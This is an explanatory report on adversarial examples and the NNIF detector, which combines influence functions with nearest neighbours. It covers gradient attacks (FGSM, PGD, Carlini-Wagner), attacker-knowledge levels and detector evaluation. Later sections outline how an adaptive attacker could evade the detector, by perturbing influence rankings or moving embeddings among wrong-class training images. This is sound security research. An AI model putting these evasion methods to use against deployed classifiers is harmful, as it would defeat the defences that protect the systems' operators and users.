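# Detecting adversarial examples with influence functions and nearest neighbours, and the limits of detector defences

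## What a detector of adversarial examples does and how it is scored

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that a neural network labels wrongly. Most of the research concerns images. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list spam and malware filters, ad-blockers, voice assistants and the reading of road signs among the possible targets of attack, though they doubt that many people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars. A detector is a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a test, which either accepts an input as natural or rejects it as adversarial.

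### Adversarial examples and distances

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced such images for every network and every sample they tried. In one set, AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The effect depends on more than the size of the change. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers right, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none right. Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on entirely different images. Researchers call this transferability, and attackers use it when they cannot inspect the system they want to fool.

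Let $x$ be a natural input, meaning one that nobody built to deceive. Another input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and the classifier labels $x'$ wrongly. Here $D$ is a distance measure and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition assumes that a change within the budget does not change the true class, so the budget cannot be large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each one by 0.5, any picture can be turned into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guess.

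For $D$ most authors choose one of the $L_p$ norms, $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$, applied to the difference $v = x' - x$. Three of them recur:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that have changed, whatever the size of the change.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

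An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Turning one of them from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an $L_0$ distance of 784, an $L_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1. A budget is therefore meaningful only when its norm is stated. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

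None of these norms matches human perception well, and real attackers need not limit themselves to changes that are small in these norms. Carlini and colleagues still defend them as a useful minimum, because a system that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. Resisting small changes does not guarantee that a system will resist larger ones or other kinds of attack.

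An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label, $t$, which the attacker chooses in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and an attacker can turn one into an untargeted attack by trying every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input. In some settings, only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants malware to be classified as harmless, but gains nothing when a harmless program is flagged as malicious.

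### Three standard attacks

Tests of detectors often use the same three attacks, all of which rely on gradients. Training a network adjusts its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss on the correct label or lower it on a chosen wrong one.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to each pixel and move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

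$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. They devised it to support an explanation. If a network behaves almost linearly, many tiny changes that all push the same way add up, and with thousands of pixels the sum is large although no pixel has moved far. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. The method is fast and weak, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using it as the only test of a defence.

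Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$. After each step it moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But the conjecture concerns one loss function, and a detector changes what the attacker has to optimise.

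The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, where the other two spend a fixed budget. In its $L_2$ form, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big).$$

The values $Z(x')_i$ are the logits, the raw scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. The second term falls as the target class overtakes its strongest rival and stops falling once its lead reaches $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the image only just crosses into the wrong class. A larger $\kappa$ makes the network more confident in its error, and the resulting images are more likely to fool other networks. The constant $c$ controls how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change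 small, and a binary search finds its value. Using logits matters because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search for an adversarial image, so no single $c$ would work throughout.

### Why researchers turned to rejection

The obvious defence is a classifier that labels adversarial inputs correctly, and early attempts to build one worked poorly. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it 100% of the time. Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels, did better, but the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way in 2017 reached only 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

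Detecting adversarial examples looked easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector only has to flag an altered image, not identify what it originally showed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the turn to detection as a response to the failures of earlier defences. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, notes that researchers largely believed detection was easier, a view he disputes. He treats a detector and its classifier as one system that can also output "reject", and counts the rejection of an unaltered input as an error. Without that rule, a system that rejected everything would count as perfectly secure. He uses the same rule in robust accuracy with detection, the stricter measure for which he proves his result.

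Detectors differ mainly in the signal they use.

- A second network learns from natural and adversarial examples to tell the two apart, sometimes from the image itself and sometimes from the inner layers of the classifier.
- Image statistics describe the pixels directly. One such method breaks an image into components, ordered by how much of the variation among natural images each accounts for, and looks for unusual weight on the minor ones.
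- Hidden features are the activations inside the classifier, above all the embedding, the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. The detector measures how typical this vector is for the class that the classifier has chosen.
- Training data can serve as a reference. A detector may compare the training examples closest to an input with those that did most to produce its label, which influence functions estimate by asking how the loss on the input would change if one training example counted for slightly more.
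- Query history helps against attackers who can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Carlini and colleagues call attacks of more than 100,000 queries "not abnormal", and a long run of nearly identical images is itself suspicious.

The list leaves out some detectors, such as those that run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and check whether the label changes. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and compares eight leading detectors on four datasets.

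All of these signals except the last assume that adversarial images differ from natural ones in some measurable way besides being misclassified. It is hard to tell whether such a difference is inherent to adversarial examples or a by-product of the particular attack that made the test images. If it is a by-product, an attacker who learns of the detector may simply use an attack that doesn't produce the difference.

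### What the attacker knows

Any claim about a detector is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker knows. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the online version of a 2013 conference paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues, distinguished attackers with perfect knowledge of a classifier from those with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner adapted this scheme to detectors and used three levels of attacker knowledge.

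A zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone and does not know that a detector is in place. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters or the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything, including the detector's parameters, and can try to defeat the classifier and detector together.

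An attacker with limited knowledge can still collect similar data, train a substitute detector in the same way, and attack the substitute with full access to it. The attacker then relies on transferability, which means that the examples that fool the substitute also fool the real detector. Testers can use the three levels of attacker knowledge to decide which experiments to run. If a zero-knowledge attack gets past the detector, the defence has failed and the other two tests add little. If a perfect-knowledge attack fails, a limited-knowledge attack should fail as well. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

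Papers do not all mean the same thing by "white-box". In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner used it for complete access to a classifier, with no detector involved. In their study of detectors a year later, they used it for perfect knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. They called limited knowledge "black-box", although that attacker could still read every weight of the classifier when the detector was a separate model. A claim that a detector withstood "white-box attacks" may therefore refer to an attacker who knew the classifier completely but did not know the detector existed, which is zero knowledge. The rest of this report uses zero, limited and perfect knowledge instead of "white-box" and "black-box".

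Carlini and colleagues use Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, to decide how much attacker knowledge a defence should have to withstand. Under this principle, defenders assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and keep secret only something small that they can easily replace, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to a zero-knowledge attacker a bare minimum. They also write that Carlini and Wagner regret not having said clearly that they included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors fail even against it.

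An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. To succeed against a detector, it must produce an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, usually by adding a penalty for detection to the quantity that the attack minimises. A standard attack run at its default settings is not adaptive, however strong it is, because its designers tuned it on other systems. Some defences also defeat standard attacks only by distorting the gradients, so that a gradient-based search fails but a different search can still find adversarial examples.

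A defence may be breakable even if its designers have tried to attack it adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading machine-learning conferences and which their designers had tried to evaluate adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they conclude that the work cannot be automated. A successful attack shows that a defence can be broken within its stated budget, but an attack may fail only because the tester did not look hard enough.

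### Thresholds, ROC curves and rare attacks

Most detectors give each input a score, which should be higher for more suspicious inputs, and reject inputs that score above a threshold. The threshold determines the true-positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of natural inputs that it rejects. Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but cannot lower them.

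You can't see this trade-off from a single accuracy figure. Suppose half of the test inputs are adversarial and a detector is right 60% of the time. It might reject 20% of the adversarial inputs and no natural ones, which could be useful. Or it might reject every adversarial input and 80% of the natural ones, which would make the classifier almost unusable.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate by plotting one against the other as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen natural one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

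The AUC can also mislead, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose one detector scores 90% of adversarial inputs above every natural input and the remaining 10% below every natural input. A second detector gives all adversarial inputs the same score, which is above 90% of natural inputs and below the other 10%. Both have an AUC of 90%, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first rejects 90% of adversarial inputs and the second rejects none. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask authors to report at least the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, and preferably the full curve. All of these figures also depend on the attack that produced the adversarial inputs, so an AUC of 99% against the fast gradient sign method is not an estimate of the AUC against an adaptive attack.

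Even a detector with good rates can flag mostly clean inputs if adversarial inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Adversarial | Natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Accepted | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

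Of the 50,090 alarms, only 95 (0.19%) are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a balanced experiment does not reveal the problem. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% still leaves 9,999 false alarms and raises the share of correct alarms only to 0.94%. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same true-positive rate, the detector could reject at most about one in 10,500 natural inputs.

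How much this matters depends on the harm done by false alarms and missed attacks. False alarms may mean that a user spends a few seconds photographing a document again, or that a hospital has to send 50,000 scans for manual review. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of accuracy on natural inputs may be unacceptable.

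## How the influence-function and nearest-neighbour detector works

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes proposed the Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions (NNIF) detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019), published in 2020 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The detector compares the training examples nearest to an input in the embedding with those that contributed most to its label, which they call the most helpful. They hypothesised that the two groups largely agree for natural inputs but not for adversarial ones.

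The hypothesis came from earlier findings about k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the most common label among its k closest training examples. Several groups had found that such a classifier, applied to a network's embeddings, mostly agrees with the network. Cohen and colleagues inferred that a network's labels depend on which training examples are nearby in the embedding, so an attack has to push the input into a region where the wrong training examples are most common. They illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and its adversarial version, plotting the 25 nearest neighbours and the 25 most helpful examples of each. The two sets overlap for the clean image but lie far apart for the adversarial one.

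Finding nearest neighbours takes only a distance calculation, but finding helpful examples is much harder and accounts for most of the method's mathematics, computation and doubtful assumptions.

### Estimating the influence of one training example

The direct way to measure how much a training example matters is to remove it, train the network again and see how the output changes. Doing this for each of 49,000 training images would take 49,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that dates from around 1980, replace the retraining with a calculation on the already trained network. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the technique to modern machine learning, and NNIF uses the formula from that paper.

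Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples, each an image with its label, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the network has weights $\theta$. The aim of training is to find the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $w$. The best weights become

$$\hat\theta_w = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + w\,L(z,\theta)\big].$$

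At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_w) + w\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_w) = 0.$$

Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_w - \hat\theta$ for the movement of the weights. If $w$ is small, $\Delta$ is small too, and a first-order Taylor expansion around $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + w\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \big[H + w\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta \approx 0,$$

where $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. The term that contains both $w$ and $\Delta$ is a product of two small quantities, so it can go. What remains is

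$$\Delta \approx -w\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This tells us how the weights move. The loss on a test input then changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement, $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$. Dividing by $w$ gives the influence score:

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its loss on a value $y$ is $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$, and the training values are 1, 2 and 6. The best $\theta$ is their mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient is $3-2=1$ for a test value of 2, and the gradients for the three training values are 2, 1 and −3. The influence scores are therefore −2, −1 and +3, which means that extra weight on 1 or 2 would lower the test loss and extra weight on 6 would raise it. Giving the value 1 an extra weight of 0.01 moves $\theta$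 to 2.980 and lowers the test loss by 0.0196, close to the 0.02 that the formula predicts.

Even in this small model, a training point's influence is different from its similarity to the test point. The training value 2 is identical to the test value, but the value 1 is twice as helpful because it pulls $\theta$ harder in the right direction.

Removing an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change in loss is $-I/n$. With only three training values, this is a large change in weight and the prediction is poor. Removing the value 1 raises the test loss by 1.5, while the predicted increase is 0.67. With 49,000 images, the change in weight is far smaller. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the first-order approximation is guaranteed to be accurate only for small enough changes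 to the model.

### What the inverse Hessian does

The gradient of a training example gives the direction in which that example pushes the weights, but how far they move depends on the rest of the training set. If the average loss rises steeply in some direction, a push that way has little effect, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. If the loss is nearly flat, the same push moves the weights a long way. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this by shrinking movement in steep directions and enlarging it in flat ones.

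The matrix is also the main practical obstacle. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid both by computing only the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient of the loss on the test input. They use the series

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \cdots,$$

which holds once the loss is scaled so that the eigenvalues of $H$ lie between 0 and 1. (The $I$ in this series is the identity matrix, not an influence score.) Starting from $v$, each round multiplies the current estimate by $I-H$ and adds $v$ again. A random training example can stand in for the whole training set when estimating $H$ in each round, and multiplying its Hessian by a vector costs about as much as computing a gradient. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 rounds and averaged ten repeats. Once $H^{-1}v$ is available, the score of each training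 example takes one further gradient and one dot product.

### Which sign and which label

Because of the minus sign in the formula, a negative score means that giving the training example more weight would lower the loss on the input. The most helpful examples therefore have the most negative scores, and the most harmful have the most positive.

Someone who reimplements NNIF from the paper can select the wrong examples, because the pseudocode does not give the direction of a sort. Cohen and colleagues compute the scores with the minus sign, sort them, and take the helpful examples from the end of the list. An ascending sort, the default in most programming languages, would put the most harmful examples there. The public implementation sorts in ascending order but gets the right examples because its library leaves out the minus sign. In Neosapience's *Source code for darkon.influence.influence*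 (2017), the score is $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)/n$, an estimate of how much the test loss would rise if the training example were removed, so the most helpful examples have the highest scores.

The loss on the input also depends on a label, and a detector does not have the true label of a new input. Cohen and colleagues describe the selected examples as those associated with the network's prediction, whether the image is natural or adversarial, and the implementation uses the predicted label in both cases. If the network classifies an adversarial image of a cat as a dog, the helpful examples are therefore those that support the label "dog". With the true label, they would be those that support "cat", and comparing them with the neighbours would no longer test the network's prediction.

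### Why the two lists should come apart

Koh and Liang compared influence directly with nearness, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The same formula applies to the last layer of a network with two classes, if the embedding $h$ replaces the pixels and only the last layer's weights count:

$$I = -\,y_t\,y\;\sigma(-y_t\theta^\top h_t)\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top h)\; h_t^\top H^{-1} h.$$

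The labels $y_t$ of the input and $y$ of the training example are +1 or −1, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. If the two embeddings point in similar directions, as measured by $h_t^\top H^{-1}h$, a training example with the same label is helpful and one with the opposite label is harmful. In this respect, helpful examples resemble neighbours. But the term $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top h)$ gives more influence to training examples that the model fits poorly, and the inverse Hessian changes how much each direction counts. When Koh and Liang left the Hessian out, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, whereas with it, many training images of a 7 were harmful for a given test image of a 7.

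Koh and Liang compare influence with nearest neighbours to argue that influence captures things nearest neighbours miss, whereas Cohen and colleagues, who propose NNIF, expect the two to agree on natural inputs. Both claims can hold, because Koh and Liang measured distance between raw pixels and NNIF measures it between embeddings, which training has already arranged by class. How closely influence and nearest neighbours agree has to be measured.

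The last-layer formula also suggests why an attack should break the agreement. Suppose an attack moves a cat's embedding just across the boundary between cat and dog. The predicted label $y_t$ flips while $\theta^\top h_t$ stays close to zero, so every influence score changes sign but keeps almost the same size. The training cats that were most helpful become the most harmful, and training dogs replace them as the most helpful examples. But the embedding has barely moved, so its nearest neighbours are still the same cats and no longer match the most helpful examples.

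If this explanation is right, the detector should make two kinds of mistake. It may flag a natural image that lies near the boundary or that the network misclassifies without any attack. It may also miss an attack that pushes the embedding well past the boundary, into the middle of the training images of dogs, because its neighbours are then dogs as well. The argument is exact only for two classes and the last layer, so it is just a guide to how larger networks behave.

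### The algorithm

A defender building the detector needs the trained classifier, its training set and a separate validation set. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, with 49,000 training images and 1,000 validation images.

1. Discard the validation images that the classifier gets wrong, and attack the rest, so that each clean image has an adversarial version.
2. For every clean and adversarial image, compute the influence of each training example on the loss for the predicted label.
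3. Select the $M$ most helpful and the $M$ most harmful training examples.
4. Sort the whole training set by distance from the image's embedding. For each selected example, record its rank (1 for the nearest neighbour, 2 for the next, and so on) and its $L_2$ distance.
5. Train a logistic regression on these numbers to separate clean images from adversarial ones.

Each image yields four groups of features: the ranks of the helpful examples, their distances, the ranks of the harmful examples and their distances. That makes $4M$ numbers. The logistic regression multiplies each number $f_j$ by a learned coefficient $b_j$ and converts the total to a probability:

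$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \sigma\Big(b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{4M} b_j f_j\Big).$$

For a new input, the defender runs the classifier to obtain a label and an embedding, repeats steps 2 to 4, and rejects the input if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The defender can also compute ranks and distances in every layer of the network, which multiplies the number of features by the number of layers. NNIF ignores the labels of the input's neighbours and uses only where the helpful and harmful examples fall among them, whereas the deep k-nearest-neighbours method checks whether the neighbours have the expected labels.

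Two choices affect how to read the results. Cohen and colleagues discarded misclassified images, so the regression was not trained on any natural images with wrong labels and cannot learn to accept them. They also chose $M$ separately for each attack, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack to expect. They used cross-validation over values from 10 to 500, and on CIFAR-10 they selected 50 for the fast gradient sign method, 200 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 450 for projected gradient descent.

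A large $M$ also gives the regression too many features for the amount of data. At $M=500$, the largest value selected, the embedding alone supplies 2,000 features, while the 1,000 validation images and their adversarial versions supply fewer than 2,000 examples after the misclassified ones are removed. Without strong regularisation, a regression with more features than examples can fit its training data almost perfectly even if the features are uninformative.

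To compute influence for 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images against 49,000 training examples, the detector needs up to 98 million scores, and each new input needs 49,000 more. To make their tests feasible, Cohen and colleagues used what they call a coarse approximation, scoring test images against a random 10,000 training examples but validation images against all 49,000. The regression therefore learns from one kind of feature and is applied to another, because the top 50 examples are the top 0.1% of the full training set but the top 0.5% of the sample. The public implementation also counts ranks within the sample, so an example that would rank 490th in the full set ranks about 100th. Cohen and colleagues accept that real use would require a large cut in computing time. They suggest, as a possible shortcut, a precomputed table that maps an input's neighbours to its most influential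 training examples.

### A toy example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the training set has six images. The cats are at A (0, 0), B (1, 0) and C (0, 1), and the dogs are at D (5, 5), E (6, 5) and F (5, 6). The network labels an image "dog" if its embedding's coordinates add up to more than 5. A clean cat image has the embedding (0.4, 0.3). An attacker alters another cat image so that its embedding is (2.5, 2.7). These coordinates add up to 5.2, just over the threshold, so the network labels the image "dog".

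| Training example | Distance from clean cat | Rank | Distance from adversarial input | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | 0.50 | 1 | 3.68 | 4 |
| B (cat) | 0.67 | 2 | 3.09 | 2 |
| C (cat) | 0.81 | 3 | 3.02 | 1 |
| D (dog) | 6.58 | 4 | 3.40 | 3 |
| E (dog) | 7.31 | 5 | 4.19 | 6 |
| F (dog) | 7.32 | 6 | 4.14 | 5 |

Let $M=2$, and suppose the most helpful examples are A and B for the clean cat, and D and F for the adversarial input. We assume these sets rather than calculate them because influence scores depend on the network's weights and Hessian, which the toy example does not specify.

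For the clean cat, the helpful examples have ranks 1 and 2 and distances 0.50 and 0.67. For the adversarial input, they have ranks 3 and 5 and distances 3.40 and 4.14. The model classifies the adversarial input as a dog, but its two nearest neighbours are cats.

A logistic regression with one feature, the mean distance $d$ to the helpful examples, can turn this into a decision. If the probability that an input is adversarial is $\sigma(2d-4)$, the clean cat, with a mean distance of 0.59, has a probability of 6%, and the adversarial input, with a mean distance of 3.77, has a probability of 97%. A threshold of 50% accepts the clean cat and rejects the adversarial input.

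The same rule fails on two other inputs. The first is an unusual but genuine cat at (2.2, 2.5), still on the cat side of the line. If its helpful examples are B and C, their distances are 2.77 and 2.66, the probability is 81%, and the detector rejects a natural image. The ranks of B and C are 2 and 1, as low as for the typical cat, so a regression that also used ranks could accept it. For the second, suppose an attacker pushes a cat to (5.2, 5.3), in the middle of the dogs. With D and F as the helpful examples, the distances are 0.36 and 0.73, the ranks are 1 and 2, and the probability is 5%, so neither distances nor ranks reveal the attack. How easily an attacker can reach such a point within a small perturbation budget depends on the network.

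### How accurate influence scores are in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the weights minimise the average loss, and that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Deep networks violate all three assumptions. Cohen and colleagues used the version of each network that scored best on the validation set, which may not minimise the training loss. Their networks also use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where derivatives do not exist. They argue that the kinks do not matter in practice because the chance of landing exactly on one is zero. The lack of convexity is a harder problem, and in 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether the method needs convexity.

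Koh and Liang checked their influence scores by removing training examples and retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. They also reported useful estimates for a convolutional network, but it had only about 2,600 weights.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of check on a range of networks. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the training examples the same way and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They began with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, because the networks for it are small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly. A network with one hidden layer of five units reached a correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening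 the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. They found that estimates for deeper networks trained on larger image sets were often wrong, and that their quality varied a lot from one test input to another.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, disputed part of this. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, their procedure differed in that they retrained only the last layer after removing an example, and they removed the training examples with the highest loss. Their results on larger networks were no more encouraging than those of Basu and colleagues. Of the networks they trained on MNIST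 and CIFAR-10, only a small one on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of weights grew.

Epifano and colleagues question whether these low correlations show that the scores are wrong, since the retraining they are compared against may itself be unreliable. When they retrained an MNIST network with one example missing, the test loss fluctuated, a sign that the network had left the minimum where it started. Removing one example in 60,000 also has so little effect that noise in training can hide it. The Spearman correlation can mislead too, and they show that it is about 0.85 both when the estimates track the true changes and when they deviate badly. They conclude that the evidence does not establish that influence scores are inaccurate. The accuracy of the scores in a network the size of ResNet-34 also remains unestablished.

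NNIF is better placed than the worst cases in that Cohen and colleagues trained with weight decay, but two features of its implementation put it at a disadvantage. It calculates influence for the weights of every layer, whereas Epifano and colleagues did so only for the last layer. It also stops the calculation of $H^{-1}v$ very early, after 49 rounds for each validation image and 5 for each test image. Neosapience's default is 10,000 rounds, though the NNIF implementation uses larger batches of training examples.

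The effect of stopping so early can be calculated from the settings. If the calculation ran to convergence, a direction in which the average loss has a curvature of 10 would get one sixth of the weight of a flat direction, which has no curvature. After 49 rounds, it gets about 40% of the flat direction's weight, and after 5 rounds about 88%. For test images, the inverse Hessian therefore has little effect unless the curvature is very large. The score is close to a plain dot product of two gradients, and the "helpful" examples are roughly those whose gradients point the same way as the input's.

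A detector can still work when its influence scores poorly predict the effect of retraining, because the regression only needs scores that differ between natural and adversarial inputs. By the last-layer formula, for example, a dot product of gradients would still change sign when the label flips, even without the Hessian. Poor estimates weaken the explanation more than the detector, because good detection rates would not show that Cohen and colleagues had found the training examples responsible for a label. They report no comparison of their scores with retraining.

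### Changing the influence ranking on purpose

For security, it matters more whether an attacker can control the scores than whether they are accurate. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that tiny changes to an image can reorder its list of influential training examples without changing the predicted label. They retrained the last layer of a large image classifier on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers, and calculated influence for that layer only.

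The attack is a version of the fast gradient sign method that targets influence scores. In the influence formula, the factor $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ depends on the training example but not on the input, so the attacker computes it once and treats it as a constant. The other factor, the gradient of the loss on the input, changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can differentiate the influence score with respect to each pixel. The attacker then takes the method's single step in the direction that reduces the influence of the three most influential training images.

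In a test on 200 images, the attack changed no pixel value by more than 8, yet on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. The influence scores before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network became even more confident in correctly labelling an image as a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. In another, the order of influence almost completely reversed. Random changes of about 10 per pixel had a much milder effect, and the rank correlation stayed at 0.8.

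Ghorbani and colleagues kept the label correct and scattered the influential examples, whereas an attacker evading NNIF needs a wrong label and helpful examples that lie close to the input in the embedding. Scattering them would probably make the input look more suspicious. The Ghorbani result therefore does not break NNIF, but it removes a reason for confidence in it by showing that an attacker can use gradients to change which training examples rank as most influential. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the input changes that most affect influence can be nearly at right angles to those that most affect the label. If this holds for larger networks, an attacker may be able to change both at once without one change undoing the other.

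The ranks are harder to attack directly. A rank is a whole number that stays constant until one training example overtakes another, so it provides no gradient. But ranks are determined by distances, which do provide gradients. An attacker could ignore influence and minimise the distance between the input's embedding and the embeddings of training images from the wrong class. This requires only ordinary gradients through the network, with no Hessian. The toy input at (5.2, 5.3) illustrates what a successful attack would produce.

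An attacker could also target the training data. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find small changes to training images that make a network misclassify chosen test images. NNIF relies on the training set both to train the classifier and as the reference for every new input, and Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with it.

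## What the detector's own tests show

Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF on three sets of small colour images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). For each set, they trained a ResNet-34 on 49,000 images, kept 1,000 for validation and tested on 10,000. In all but one of their experiments, the attacker has zero knowledge, which they call the "black-box" setting.

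The tests used six attacks. Three are standard: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes few pixels, repeatedly picking the one or two that most affect the loss. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, moves the image towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The elastic-net attack (EAD) uses the CW objective with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

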